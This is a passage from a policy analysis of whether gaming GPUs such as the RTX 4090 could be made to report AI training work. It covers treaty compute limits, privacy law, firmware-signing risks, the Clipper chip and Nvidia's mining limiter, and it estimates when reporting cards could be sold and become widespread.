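| Total processing performance, as in US export rules | 48 | 38 |
| Memory | 53 | 40 |

The two speed measures differ by a factor of two because the export rules count a gaming card's faster, less precise 16-bit mode. A treaty covering gaming cards would have to specify which mode to count. Otherwise, an operator with 60 RTX 4090s could claim to be under the limit while an inspector disagreed.

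A household with one or two cards is far below either figure, but an internet café, a film studio or a university laboratory might not be. A café with 50 RTX 4090s on one local network would exceed the limit by the export-rule measure, even if nobody there had ever trained a model. The countries in the agreement would have to find such places before they could exempt them, register them or ask the owners to use slower cards.

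The limit is strict compared with what gaming cards can do. MIRI's draft would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. At 30% of peak speed and with perfect networking, 96 RTX 4090s would take almost seven years to do that much computation. The margin makes sense for an agreement meant to last, because better training methods could let people do more with the same hardware and someone could combine several small clusters.

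MIRI's draft relies on gathering powerful chips in places that inspectors can watch, rather than requiring a usage report from every card. That approach is easier to enforce than a reporting rule for millions of homes. A person who fine-tuned a model on one RTX 4090 would stay well below the cluster limit, and the 27-hour job described earlier uses about 1/200,000 of the computing the draft allows in a training run.

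### Compulsory reporting from firmware

No publicly known bill, regulation or draft treaty specifically requires consumer GPUs to report their AI work through firmware. The research designs described earlier are all for data-centre chips.

Extending the Chip Security Act to monitor AI computing on consumer GPUs would take several changes. Deleting the exclusion for products not marketed for data centres would bring the RTX 4090 and 5090 back under the Act, but the RTX 5080 and everything slower would remain outside the export classes. Congress would also have to apply the requirements inside the United States. The June amendment does not do this, and export law gives the Commerce Department little basis for it. The Act would also need to require checks on what a card is computing, because a card's location does not show whether its owner is training a prohibited model.

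## Would compulsory reporting from personal computers be safe and acceptable?

A law requiring gaming cards to report AI work would apply almost entirely to people who had done nothing wrong. Opponents of chip tracking have mostly been thinking of data-centre chips. For chips in people's homes, the privacy objection is much stronger, and the fear of losing foreign customers is somewhat weaker.

### What a card's records reveal

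An hourly record of how heavily a graphics card is used also shows when someone is at the computer. Over a few weeks, it would show when the household goes to bed and whether anybody is home on weekdays. Readings taken many times a second can reveal what is on the screen, as the experiment with video clips showed. A location check precise to 44 km could show that a student has taken a gaming laptop home for the holidays.

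The weekly report described earlier contains far less, but it includes the hours the card was switched on. A burglar who obtained the data could take two weeks of zeros in August as a sign that the house was empty.

Owners would also have to trust that nobody would find new uses for the records. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. They add that a company such as Nvidia could use monitoring to find customers who breach its terms by connecting large numbers of gaming cards for AI training. Promises that monitoring will stay voluntary may not last either. Nvidia announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence as "opt-in", but within a year had made it compulsory for some overseas cloud companies.

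### European and American law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Nvidia would not need the owner's consent to collect usage reports if a law required it to collect them. The owner also could not have the record erased while the law required Nvidia to keep it. But the law would have to serve a public interest and be proportionate to that interest.

The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent to read information stored on a person's computer, even if the information is not personal, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. This rule is why websites show cookie banners, and it would probably cover reading a counter on a graphics card. Member states can make exceptions for national security or fighting crime, but these must be proportionate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving part of the rule into the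 GDPR.

The EU's Court of Justice has been strict about laws that require collecting data on everybody. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of practically all Europeans' communications, partly because most of those people had no connection to crime. A reporting duty covering every gaming card would have the same weakness. The court has been more flexible about data that reveal little. In 2024 it accepted that France could use stored internet addresses against online piracy, if providers kept them strictly apart from data that could expose a person's private life. A rounded total from each card would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge than hourly readings.

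In the United States, the main obstacle is the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches by the government. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal agents carried out a search when they pointed a heat camera at a house to look for lamps used to grow cannabis. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the government generally needs a warrant for long-term location records from a mobile phone, even though the phone company holds them. The government would therefore struggle to argue that owners had given up their privacy because the reports went to Nvidia first.

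The closest precedent concerns smart meters that the city of Naperville, Illinois, installed to record each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. A federal appeals court held in 2018 that collecting these readings was a search, because they showed what was happening inside the home. But it found the search reasonable, because the city wanted the data to run its electricity network and not to prosecute anyone. The court warned that more frequent readings or easier police access could change the result. A weekly total from a GPU would reveal less than those meters did, but its purpose would be much closer to law enforcement.

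The Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves, might also apply. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for possessing an unregistered firearm because registering it would have meant admitting to a crime. A GPU owner could make a similar argument about reporting an illegal training run, though a court might decide that a reading from a chip's counter is not the owner's testimony. No court is known to have ruled on compulsory usage reports from GPUs.

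### Ways to reveal less

The simplest way to protect privacy is to send less data. A card could report one rounded total every three months, which would hide bedtimes and most holidays, but also short bursts of work. A card that trained a model day and night for two weeks would report the same total as one that ran equally hard for a little under four hours every evening for the whole three months.

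Cards could instead report only above a threshold. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, a duty the Supreme Court upheld in 1974. If the threshold for a gaming card were 5 × 10^19 tensor-core operations a month, an RTX 4090 running non-stop at 30% of its training peak would reach it in about 12 days.

| Use of one RTX 4090 | Tensor-core operations a month | Share of the threshold |
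|---|---|---|
| Games with AI upscaling, 20 hours a week | 1.9 × 10^18 | 4% |
| One 27-hour fine-tuning job a week | 2.1 × 10^19 | 42% |
| Training day and night | 1.3 × 10^20 | 257% |

Most gamers and hobbyists would never have to send their totals. But the operator of a hidden cluster could stay below the threshold by using about 2.6 times as many cards and running each one less. People have avoided cash reporting in a similar way, by splitting large deposits into small ones, and Congress made that a crime in 1986.

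A threshold also makes blocked reports hard to detect, because a card with nothing to report looks the same as a card whose owner has blocked its reports. Every card would therefore have to send a regular signed message confirming that it was below the limit. The standard for Trusted Platform Modules includes an anonymous way to do this, direct anonymous attestation, which lets a device prove that it is genuine without revealing which device it is. The regulator would then know how many cards had reported, but not which ones had not.

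The chip could check its own records and send only a signed yes or no, as suggested earlier for the workload classifier. The regulator would then see none of the underlying readings, but the regulator also could not look for the cause of a false alarm. The card could keep an encrypted log for disputed cases, but then the police might seize the log.

All these methods require people to trust the hardware. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware to be the biggest problem with trusted execution environments, which are protected processing areas like the H100's. Owners can read the source code of a program like the Fleet Intelligence agent, but they can't easily check that a finished chip contains only the circuits its maker described. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* describes designs that would apply rules on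 the device itself, even offline, without sending out private data, but says they are not ready.

### One signing key for millions of machines

If each card has its own private key, a thief who extracts one can forge reports from only that card. Theft of the key Nvidia uses to sign firmware would be more dangerous, because a whole generation of cards may accept firmware signed with it. Someone who stole that key, or took control of the update service, could install a meter that sends false reports on millions of PCs, or stop the cards from working.

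Similar things have happened on a smaller scale. In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to make malicious software look like Nvidia's. The certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them. Updates can also do great damage without an attacker, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If a faulty metering update disabled 1% of 100 million gaming cards, a million people would lose the use of a card.

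Even if those keys stayed safe, one flaw shared by all the cards could defeat every meter. Rohlf (2024) compares controls on AI chips to the copy protection on films and games, and expects a determined adversary to find any flaw in the controls.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location checks could compromise the systems that chips run. But Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* cites unnamed software experts who say Nvidia could build such checks without weakening security. Both could be right, because the danger depends on what the new firmware can do and how it reaches the card.

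Nvidia signs the firmware and drivers for these cards, so attackers already have a reason to steal its keys. Compulsory reporting would increase the danger most if owners could no longer refuse an update, or if the reporting firmware could switch off the card. A meter that could only count and sign would be safer. Nvidia could also send each update to 0.1% of cards first, so that the fault in the example would disable 1,000 cards instead of a million. Requiring several parties to sign each update, as in flexHEG, would protect against the theft of one key but would slow urgent repairs.

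### The Clipper chip

In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, chief security officer David Reber Jr. uses the Clipper chip as a warning against building government access into hardware. The National Security Agency developed this encryption chip for telephones, and the White House announced it in April 1993. It was meant to keep calls private from everyone except officials with legal authority to listen.

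Each Clipper chip had a secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. During a call, the chip sent out a short block of data containing its serial number and an encrypted version of the key for that call. Officials with a wiretap order could use the serial number to request both halves of the chip's key, then combine them to decrypt the call. The receiving chip would work only if the block passed a check, which was supposed to stop people from leaving the block out.

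In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the check was too weak. It used a 16-bit number, so a random block would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. Someone with a modified device could find a false block in under an hour and make an encrypted call that the government could not decrypt. The chip was voluntary and its encryption method was secret, so businesses and private buyers had little reason to choose it. The government bought most of the phones sold, and the programme had effectively failed by 1996.

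The flaw Blaze found helped users evade the government, whereas Nvidia emphasises that the chip's flaws could help malicious outsiders. Evasion is also the main technical risk for a usage report. A modern signature would be much harder to guess, taking roughly 10^38 attempts, but an owner could still look for a weakness elsewhere in the meter. The analogy also holds for public trust, because in both cases people would pay for a part that serves the government rather than them.

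The comparison with Clipper is weaker on secrecy. A thief with both halves of the Clipper keys could have listened to private calls. A usage report doesn't require a copy of the chip's private key, and a thief who stole a registry of public keys could not use it to read anything or forge a report. The table also includes an operating licence, which is closer to the kill switches that Nvidia warns about.

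| | Clipper chip | Usage report | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power given to the authority | Listening to calls | Seeing how much work a card did | Deciding whether a card can run |
| Secret kept outside the device | Copies of the chips' keys | Firmware-signing key | Firmware-signing and licence-signing keys |
| Result if the system goes wrong | Outsiders could hear private calls | Reports could leak or be false | Cards could stop working |

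A reporting law could lead to a licensing law. The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch, but Congressman Bill Foster plans to propose next year that advanced processors verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

Nvidia accepts optional features that the user controls, such as a phone's "remote wipe", and monitoring that customers know about and consent to. A compulsory report would not meet these conditions, even if it were fully public and could not disable anything. Calling it a backdoor would still be misleading, because an openly documented counter gives nobody secret access to the PC.

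### Would buyers go elsewhere?

China has already reacted strongly to the possibility of tracking. In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. The H20 is a data-centre GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. *Nvidia warns of disaster* reports that the regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. The regulator also demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied the allegation, and Reber's post followed within days.

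In discussing the Chip Security Act, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) asked whether Washington was extending its power in the name of security. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good reasons to verify where their chips are, but argues that a government mandate would make buyers doubt the security and privacy of American technology.

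Supporters say verification would increase exports. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that without it, officials have to choose between broad restrictions, which push customers towards Chinese chips, and freer sales, which make smuggling easier. A U.S. House of Representatives text from August 2025 similarly predicted more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They think governments might need extremely high confidence in the monitoring before relaxing existing controls, but that monitoring could at least make new restrictions on other countries less likely.

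Some evidence suggests that demand can survive political distrust. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to secure Nvidia capacity because they feared tighter US rules. But those companies wanted scarce data-centre chips for their businesses, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how someone would choose a gaming card.

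If a US law covered all American designers, a gamer who disliked reporting would have few new cards to choose from, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American. The Chinese company Moore Threads also sells gaming cards and could advertise that they have no meter, and many people could keep their old card. The promise of more exports matters less for gaming cards, because most already fall below the US export threshold. Verification might help Nvidia sell the RTX 5090 in more countries, but Nvidia can already sell the RTX 5070 freely.

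### Burdening every owner to find a few

The case for compulsory reporting depends on how many dangerous projects it would find that other methods would miss. Suppose the extra parts cost $20 per card and 100 million cards have them. If the system found the ten hidden clusters of 100 cards each imagined earlier, the parts would have cost $200 million per cluster. That is more than 300 times the price of the cards in each cluster, even at $6,000 a card, and it leaves out the cost of investigating false alarms.

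Those ten clusters would also be far too small to train a leading model. Investigators could start looking for a large enough cluster by checking sales and electricity records, without monitoring any households. A single card, by contrast, could help someone write malicious software, but its operation count would look like that of any other card running a language model.

Reporting would be easier to justify if dangerous models came to need much less computing to train. If 10^23 FLOP were enough, 100 RTX 4090s could do the work in about 7.7 months under perfect conditions, drawing 45 kilowatts. Electricity and sales records would be less likely to expose such a small cluster, so the cards' own counts of their computing would be more useful.

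Lennart Heim, who studies how governments can use computing power to regulate AI, has argued for tempering enthusiasm about on-chip mechanisms. In a 2024 essay, he called for clear reasoning linking the risk to the protection a mechanism would provide. Such mechanisms also share the limits of regulating AI through computing power, because better training methods reduce the hardware needed and older chips without the mechanism remain in use. This criticism applies well to gaming cards. In a 2023 interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim said that export controls target the chips used in data centres for AI training.

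Defenders of on-chip mechanisms accept part of this. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* acknowledges significant limits on what the hardware could verify, and suggests that mechanisms that check a few specific properties might be easier and more desirable than general ones. O'Gara and colleagues argue for starting research early because new hardware takes a long time to reach the market and because governments may later want options that nobody has built. They want the mechanisms aimed at frontier developers, not the many smaller users of AI hardware. They cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for those chips would affect few other activities.

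A government could similarly narrow a rule for gaming cards by covering only those with at least 24 GB of memory. By the earlier estimate, this would reduce the number of affected cards from 100 million to between 1 and 4 million. But Rohlf warns that adversaries will choose capable chips that lack the mechanism. About 3.4 RTX 5070s match the training speed of one RTX 5090, so someone with enough money could avoid the rule by buying 5070s instead, although their limited memory would make large models harder to train.

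## How soon could consumer cards that report be on sale?

If a government decided in mid-2027 to require new gaming cards to send signed usage reports, the first such cards could reach shops in early 2029 at best, though late 2031 is more realistic. The early date depends on Nvidia's gaming chips already containing a key that outsiders could check, and it is not publicly known whether they do. The later date allows time to design a new chip. Nvidia could update cards that people already own before either date, but their owners could easily falsify the reports or refuse the update.

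### Updating cards people already own

Nvidia can change what a card does after selling it, because the card accepts firmware signed by Nvidia. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states should handle advanced AI, argues that firmware could add quite elaborate functions to AI chips without a physical redesign. For example, a chip could disable its main functions if it detected that it had crossed a border or that someone had tampered with it. The paper acknowledges that these functions would not be perfectly secure, but they are meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

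Petrie estimates in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) that a firmware update could add offline licensing to AI chips with common security features within a year. Determined attackers might still get around it, but only by unreliable or very expensive means. A usage meter needs many of the same parts, so a year is a reasonable guess for programming one.

The update couldn't give a GeForce card two things it would need. The first is a key that a verifier has reason to trust. New firmware could make a card in someone's home generate a key, but Nvidia couldn't tell whether that key came from a real RTX 4090 or from a program imitating one. If GeForce chips left the factory with a suitable unused key, and Nvidia kept a record of it, an update could start using that key.

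The other is a protected counter. An update could read the card's performance counters. Ansari points out that firmware interfaces can already reach them, but that chip designers built them for debugging, not to resist tampering. The firmware could save a running total in the card's permanent memory, but without a counter that can only go up, a skilled owner could restore an earlier total.

Owners would also have to install the update. In 2021 Nvidia added Resizable BAR, which speeds up some games by letting the PC's processor reach all of the card's memory at once. Wccftech (2021) reported that owners of existing RTX 30 cards had to install new card firmware themselves to get it. A meter would give owners no benefit in return for the risk that a failed firmware update leaves the card unusable.

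Nvidia could instead put the meter in the driver and support new games only in drivers that include it. Most gamers would then have the meter within months. But the people a regulator is looking for, those training models, don't need support for new games and could avoid the meter for years by keeping an old driver.

### New firmware on newly made cards

A maker has more control over cards it hasn't sold yet, because it can install the firmware at the factory and block older versions. Nvidia did this with Lite Hash Rate (LHR), its 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining. Miners repeat a calculation called a hash to try to earn newly issued currency, and a card's hash rate is how many hashes it completes each second. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Nvidia announced that the RTX 3060 would go on sale on 25 February 2021 with drivers that recognised the Ethereum mining algorithm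 and cut the card's hash rate by about half.

Ethereum's mining algorithm consists almost entirely of reading memory at random, and memory bandwidth limits its speed. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, explains that these traits made Ethereum mining easy to distinguish from games and even from other computing work. Smith had not seen NVIDIA's limiter slow down anything else. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) notes that owners could still mine some other currencies at full speed.

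Nvidia seems to have developed LHR, its cryptocurrency mining limiter, quickly. Smith's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021) dates the mining boom to the six months before mid-March 2021. Unless Nvidia began work before the boom, development took about five months.

The first version of the hash rate limit lasted less than three weeks. Nvidia had described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter*. But Nvidia accidentally released a test driver, which the cards accepted because it had a genuine signature and no expiry date. Some of the driver's other checks still worked and preserved part of the limit.

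About two months later, in mid-May, Nvidia began shipping revised RTX 3060s. It then added the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, whose firmware did not work with drivers older than a set version. Those three models had already been on sale for six to eight months without a limiter. Nvidia could therefore add a restriction to cards in production without waiting for the next generation.

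Nvidia did not try to limit cards it had already sold. Matt Wuebbling of Nvidia told buyers in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the lower hash rate applied only to newly made cards with an LHR label. Smith suspected that the label was partly a legal precaution, because Nvidia was adding a limit that the original cards did not have. Slowing down cards that people already owned would have been legally riskier.

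The revised limiter held for about a year. *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* (Harmer, 2022) reported that people had partly or fully defeated all three versions by 19 May 2022. Ethereum stopped using GPUs that September. Nvidia removed the limiter in October without mentioning the change in the driver's release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer confirmed the removal by mining a currency closely related to Ethereum on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose hash rate rose from 75 million to more than 103 million hashes a second with the new driver.

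A usage meter would attract fewer attackers than LHR did. Smith estimated the mining profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at around $5 a day, so every miner with an LHR card had a reason to want the limit removed. A meter that only counts usage would not restrict what gamers can do with their cards. The few people with something to hide would still want to defeat it, and they could all use the same published method. It would be unwise to count on a firmware meter resisting attack for much more than a year without repairs.

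Unlike LHR, the meter would also need a way to prove its readings to someone outside the PC. Nvidia could add this with new firmware alone only if its gaming chips already contain the right security hardware. The RTX 5090 shares its chip design with the RTX PRO 6000, so it may have security hardware that Nvidia doesn't use in the gaming version. If that hardware is good enough, reporting cards would be on sale in about 18 months, after a year of programming and another six months for testing, factory registration of keys and production.

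### Designing a new chip

If the hardware isn't good enough, Nvidia has to add a key, a protected counter or both to a new chip. Petrie writes that hardware "typically takes years to design and manufacture". GPU makers rarely publish a schedule for each stage, so the durations in this table are rough estimates. Stages overlap, so the table counts only the time each one adds.

| Stage | What happens | Fast | Middle | Slow |
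|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers settle what the meter counts and who can check it | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Design | They write the circuits in code and lay them out on the chip | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Verification | They simulate the chip and attack the design to find errors | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| First chips | The factory makes samples | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Qualification | Engineers test the samples and correct faults | 4 | 7 | 10 |
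| Volume production | The factory and the card makers build up stock | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | | 25 months | 39 months | 56 months |

If engineers find a serious fault during qualification and firmware can't work around it, they have to change the design and wait months for new samples. The slow column includes time for one such redesign. A security flaw in the meter is a particular problem at this stage, because the chip would still run games perfectly well and its maker would be tempted to sell it.

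Designing the meter probably wouldn't be the slowest step. Petrie points out that modern chips already include many ready-made circuits from outside suppliers, so adding security blocks would be standard procedure, although adding thousands of them could complicate the layout. But the meter would have to be sold as part of a GPU, and new GeForce generations come out only about every two years. The RTX 30 series arrived in September 2020, the RTX 4090 25 months later in October 2022, and the RTX 5090 27 months after that, in January 2025.

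If Nvidia keeps launching a generation every 26 months, the next ones will arrive around March 2027, May 2029, July 2031, September 2033 and November 2035. The memory shortage that has pushed up the price of the RTX 5090 could easily delay some of these. Without delays, a decision in July 2027 would come after the first launch and 22 months before the second. That is too late for both, because the work takes 25 months even in the fast column. A feature that misses one generation normally has to wait two years for the next, unless Nvidia pays to manufacture and test a revised chip in between.

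The first card that reports would probably also be expensive. In the RTX 30 series, the RTX 3080 came out five months before the cheaper RTX 3060.

### What researchers have estimated

The published estimates are for data-centre chips, and most give the time needed once chipmakers start work. The last column shows the date each one implies, assuming work started when the estimate was published.

| Source | Published | Estimate | Resulting date |
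|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | January 2024 | 18 months to 4 years of work by leading firms | July 2025 to January 2028 |
| Petrie, on firmware licensing | April 2024 | Within a year | April 2025 |
| Petrie and colleagues, on flexHEG | August 2024 | "Several years" of research and development | None given |
| *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | June 2025 | A goal of deployment by 2027 | 2027 |
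| Ansari | April 2026 | Repeats the CNAS range | October 2027 to April 2030 |

Two of these dates, April 2025 and July 2025, have passed without the mechanisms going on sale. The engineering estimates could still be right, because they count working time and no law made chipmakers start the work. But that also makes them little help in predicting a sale date. Ansari repeated CNAS's range 27 months after CNAS published it, and still rated on-chip metering "requires R&D". That rating corresponds to steps 2 and 3 on the nine-step technology readiness scale, where 9 is a proven product.

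The 2027 date for flexHEG is a design goal, chosen so that the mechanism could go into large data centres then under construction. Meeting it now looks very unlikely. Ansari quotes the flexHEG researchers as saying that a high standard of physical security "could take several years" and that early versions may have to compromise on it.

CNAS also considered physical security the main difficulty. It thought chipmakers could probably fill the other gaps with moderate effort, since AI chips already had many of the necessary parts. Gaming cards need more work because outsiders can't yet check a GeForce card's identity. But a gaming card that only had to deter ordinary owners could do without a sealed enclosure, which would avoid some of the hardest work.

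RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, has looked at adapting the counters already in the H100. According to Ansari, its researchers thought this possible if designers added circuits to enforce a limit set by a licence. They also called for more research into keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary physically holds the hardware. Owners hold their own gaming cards, so this research would have to come first if the reports were to be used as evidence against them.

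### Law and standards

Nvidia's engineers can't complete the specification until someone decides what the cards must report. The Chip Security Act had spent 19 months in Congress by December 2026 and would give the Commerce Department up to another year to issue a final rule. A law about computers in people's homes would probably meet more resistance.

Two earlier mandates for consumer electronics each took more than three years to take effect. In February 1996 the US Congress ordered television makers to include the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by their rating. Regulators settled the technical rules in March 1998, and every new set with a screen of 13 inches or more had to comply by January 2000. Full compliance took almost four years from the law, even though the V-chip needed no secret key and sent no data back. The European Union's common charger took just over three years,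 from the proposal in September 2021 to the requirement on new phones in December 2024. Its connector, USB-C, was already in wide use.

A standard for usage reports would have to cover the message format, the units of work, key registration and the tests a card must pass. AMD and Intel would have to follow it too. CNAS recommends that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards and reference designs for data-centre chips, and that the government offer prizes for finding flaws in existing security hardware. Some of that work would also apply to gaming cards.

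Makers don't have to wait for a final rule to begin work. Nvidia might start on the parts that any version of the rule would require, such as the key, while officials debated reporting thresholds. This would be risky, because a late change to what the meter must count could mean altering the chip.

### Three dates

The scenarios below start with a government's decision on 1 July 2027 to require reports from new gaming cards. Each date is when the first card with a working meter goes on sale in a country that requires one.

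| | Optimistic | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | New firmware on an existing chip | New chip | New chip |
| Law and standards before engineering starts | None; they run alongside | 12 months | 36 months |
| Engineering and production | 18 months | 39 months | 56 months |
| Card ready | January 2029 | October 2031 | March 2035 |
| First sale | Early 2029 | Late 2031 | Late 2035 |
| Strength of the reports | Adapted counters, open to skilled attack | Protected key and counter | Protected key and counter, with evidence of tampering |

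The optimistic date is possible only if the GeForce generation due around March 2027 contains a usable key, lawmakers finish within a year, and regulators accept counters that a skilled owner might defeat. If the key is missing, Nvidia would need a new chip, which would be ready in August 2029 at the earliest, even if work started on the day of the decision. Nvidia would then have to delay the May 2029 generation by three months or sell the meter in a revised chip later.

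In the middle case, officials publish a draft standard after a year and engineers start designing from it. The chip is ready in October 2031, three months after the projected launch of that year's generation. That projection could easily be wrong by more than three months, and Nvidia might delay the launch to avoid selling cards that would soon be illegal. If Nvidia neither delayed the launch nor issued a revised chip, the first sale wouldn't happen until about September 2033.

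AI tools may shorten some of the engineering. If they halved the time for design and verification in the middle case, the chip would be ready in January 2031. That would remove most of the risk of missing the July 2031 generation, but the chip would still be far too late for the 2029 generation. The factory would still need the same time to make the chips, and Congress the same time to pass the law.

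In the slow case, legislation, standards and a court challenge take three years, and the chip developed afterwards needs a second round of samples. The chip would be ready in March 2035 and go on sale with the generation of cards due that November, more than eight years after the decision.

A maker could shorten the wait by building in the metering hardware before any law required it. CNAS notes that governments needn't use such features as soon as chips have them, so a meter could stay off until a law required its use. But buyers might dislike an inactive meter as much as a working one. Makers also have little time left to add one to the May 2029 generation. Work would have had to start in February 2026 at the middle pace, and would have to start by April 2027 at the fast pace.

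## How long until most cards in use could report?

If a government decided in July 2027 to require reports from new gaming cards, half of the cards in use could probably report by about 2035. The plausible range is 2032 to 2040, depending mainly on when the first reporting cards go on sale. Reaching 90% would take several more years. Even then, millions of older cards would work without a meter, and anyone who wanted to avoid reporting could buy them.

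### How many cards there are

Nobody counts all the cards in use (the installed base), so estimates start from sales. According to the market research firm Jon Peddie Research (JPR), manufacturers shipped 34.7 million desktop graphics cards in 2024 (Gadget Review, *Nvidia Claims 94% of Desktop GPU Sales*) and 44.8 million in 2025 (eTeknix, *Graphics Card Sales Fall 9.9% as Desktop PCs Recover Slowly*, 2026). Manufacturers shipped about 35.5 million more in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of about 115 million in less than three years.

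Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* (2026) reports that Nvidia also shipped about 6.1 million separate GPUs for notebooks and compact PCs in the second quarter of 2026, while AMD and Intel shipped almost none. At that rate, these machines add about 24 million GPUs a year.

Jon Peddie Research (JPR) counts the cards that manufacturers ship, including those that end up in warehouses or AI servers rather than gamers' PCs. Its estimates of cards in use are less certain than its shipment figures. *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) forecasts 193 million desktop cards in use at the end of 2030. Less than two years earlier, *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (Jon Peddie Research, 2024) had forecast only 119 million for the end of 2028.

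Another estimate uses data from Steam, Valve's online games shop. In a series of forum posts, *Monthly Steam hardware survey analysis*, Conina (2026) guesses that there are ten times as many active Steam PCs as users online at once, or about 427 million. If 58% of them have an Nvidia GPU with tensor cores, as in Valve's November 2025 survey, that makes about 250 million.

The earlier examples assumed 100 million cards, which is therefore probably too low, perhaps by a factor of two or more. The number of false alarms and the total cost of meters would rise in proportion. At the same average speed as before, 250 million cards would equal about 10 million H100s, slightly above the top of the earlier range.

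The earlier figure of 1 to 4 million cards with at least 24 GB of memory may also be too low. ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) gives the 24 GB share of Steam PCs as 2.3%, or about 10 million on Conina's guess. But the share was 5.4% a month earlier, and ownership of such expensive cards would not fall by more than half in a month, so at least one of the two shares must be wrong.

### A simple model of replacement

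Suppose that sales are steady and that every card has the same chance of going out of use each year, whatever its age. If cards last L years on average, the share of cards in use that are less than t years old is

1 − exp(−t/L).

If every card sold after a certain date has a meter, this is also the share that can report t years after that date. With L = 5 years, half the cards have a meter after 3.5 years and 90% after 11.5.

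Valve's monthly survey of Steam users' hardware offers a way to test this. Each new Nvidia generation can stand in for a new feature, because both appear only in cards sold after launch. The table uses July 2024 figures from *A closer look at the recent Steam hardware survey* (Dow, 2024) and November 2025 figures from *State of GPU Hardware (End of Year 2025)* (Bulatov, 2025). It counts only Nvidia GPUs, because the survey has failed to identify many AMD cards.

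| GPUs counted as new | Survey | Years since launch | Actual share | Model with L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 50 series | Nov 2025 | 0.8 | 12% | 15% |
| RTX 40 series | July 2024 | 1.8 | 20% | 30% |
| RTX 40 series and newer | Nov 2025 | 3.1 | 43% | 46% |
| RTX 30 series and newer | July 2024 | 3.8 | 53% | 53% |
| RTX 30 series and newer | Nov 2025 | 5.2 | 73% | 65% |
| GTX 16 and RTX 20 series and newer | Nov 2025 | 7.2 | 90% | 76% |
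| GTX 10 series and newer | Nov 2025 | 9.5 | 98% | 85% |

The model is close to the actual figures around the halfway point, which they reach after about 3.6 years. It is too fast in the first two years and much too slow after five. On Steam, 90% of Nvidia GPUs belonged to generations launched within the previous 7.2 years, whereas the model predicts 11.5 years to reach 90%.

The late error arises because owners are more likely to give up an old card than a new one. PC Gamer's *What a difference a year makes* (2024) reports that the GTX 10 series, launched in 2016, fell from 16% to 11% of surveyed PCs between October 2023 and October 2024. Its share fell by almost a third in a year, while the model with L = 5 predicts that owners would retire only 18% of cards. The share of the RTX 30 series, launched in 2020, barely changed over the same period.

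The slow start has more to do with how Nvidia launches products. Nvidia releases its most expensive cards first, and shops keep selling the previous generation. Figures in *Monthly Steam hardware survey analysis* (Conina, 2025) show that recent Nvidia generations took 7 to 11 months to reach 5% of Steam PCs. In the model, they would take only 3 or 4.

A straight line fits the first five years better than the model's curve, with new generations gaining about 14% of the fleet a year. If sales were steady, that would imply a mean life of about seven years, including time with later owners. JPR's figures give a shorter life of 4.6 years (a forecast of 193 million cards divided by average sales of about 42 million a year), but JPR may have assumed a lifetime to calculate the 193 million. Setting L to 5 is therefore reasonable for estimating when half the cards will have a feature, but not when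 nearly all will.

### How far to trust the survey

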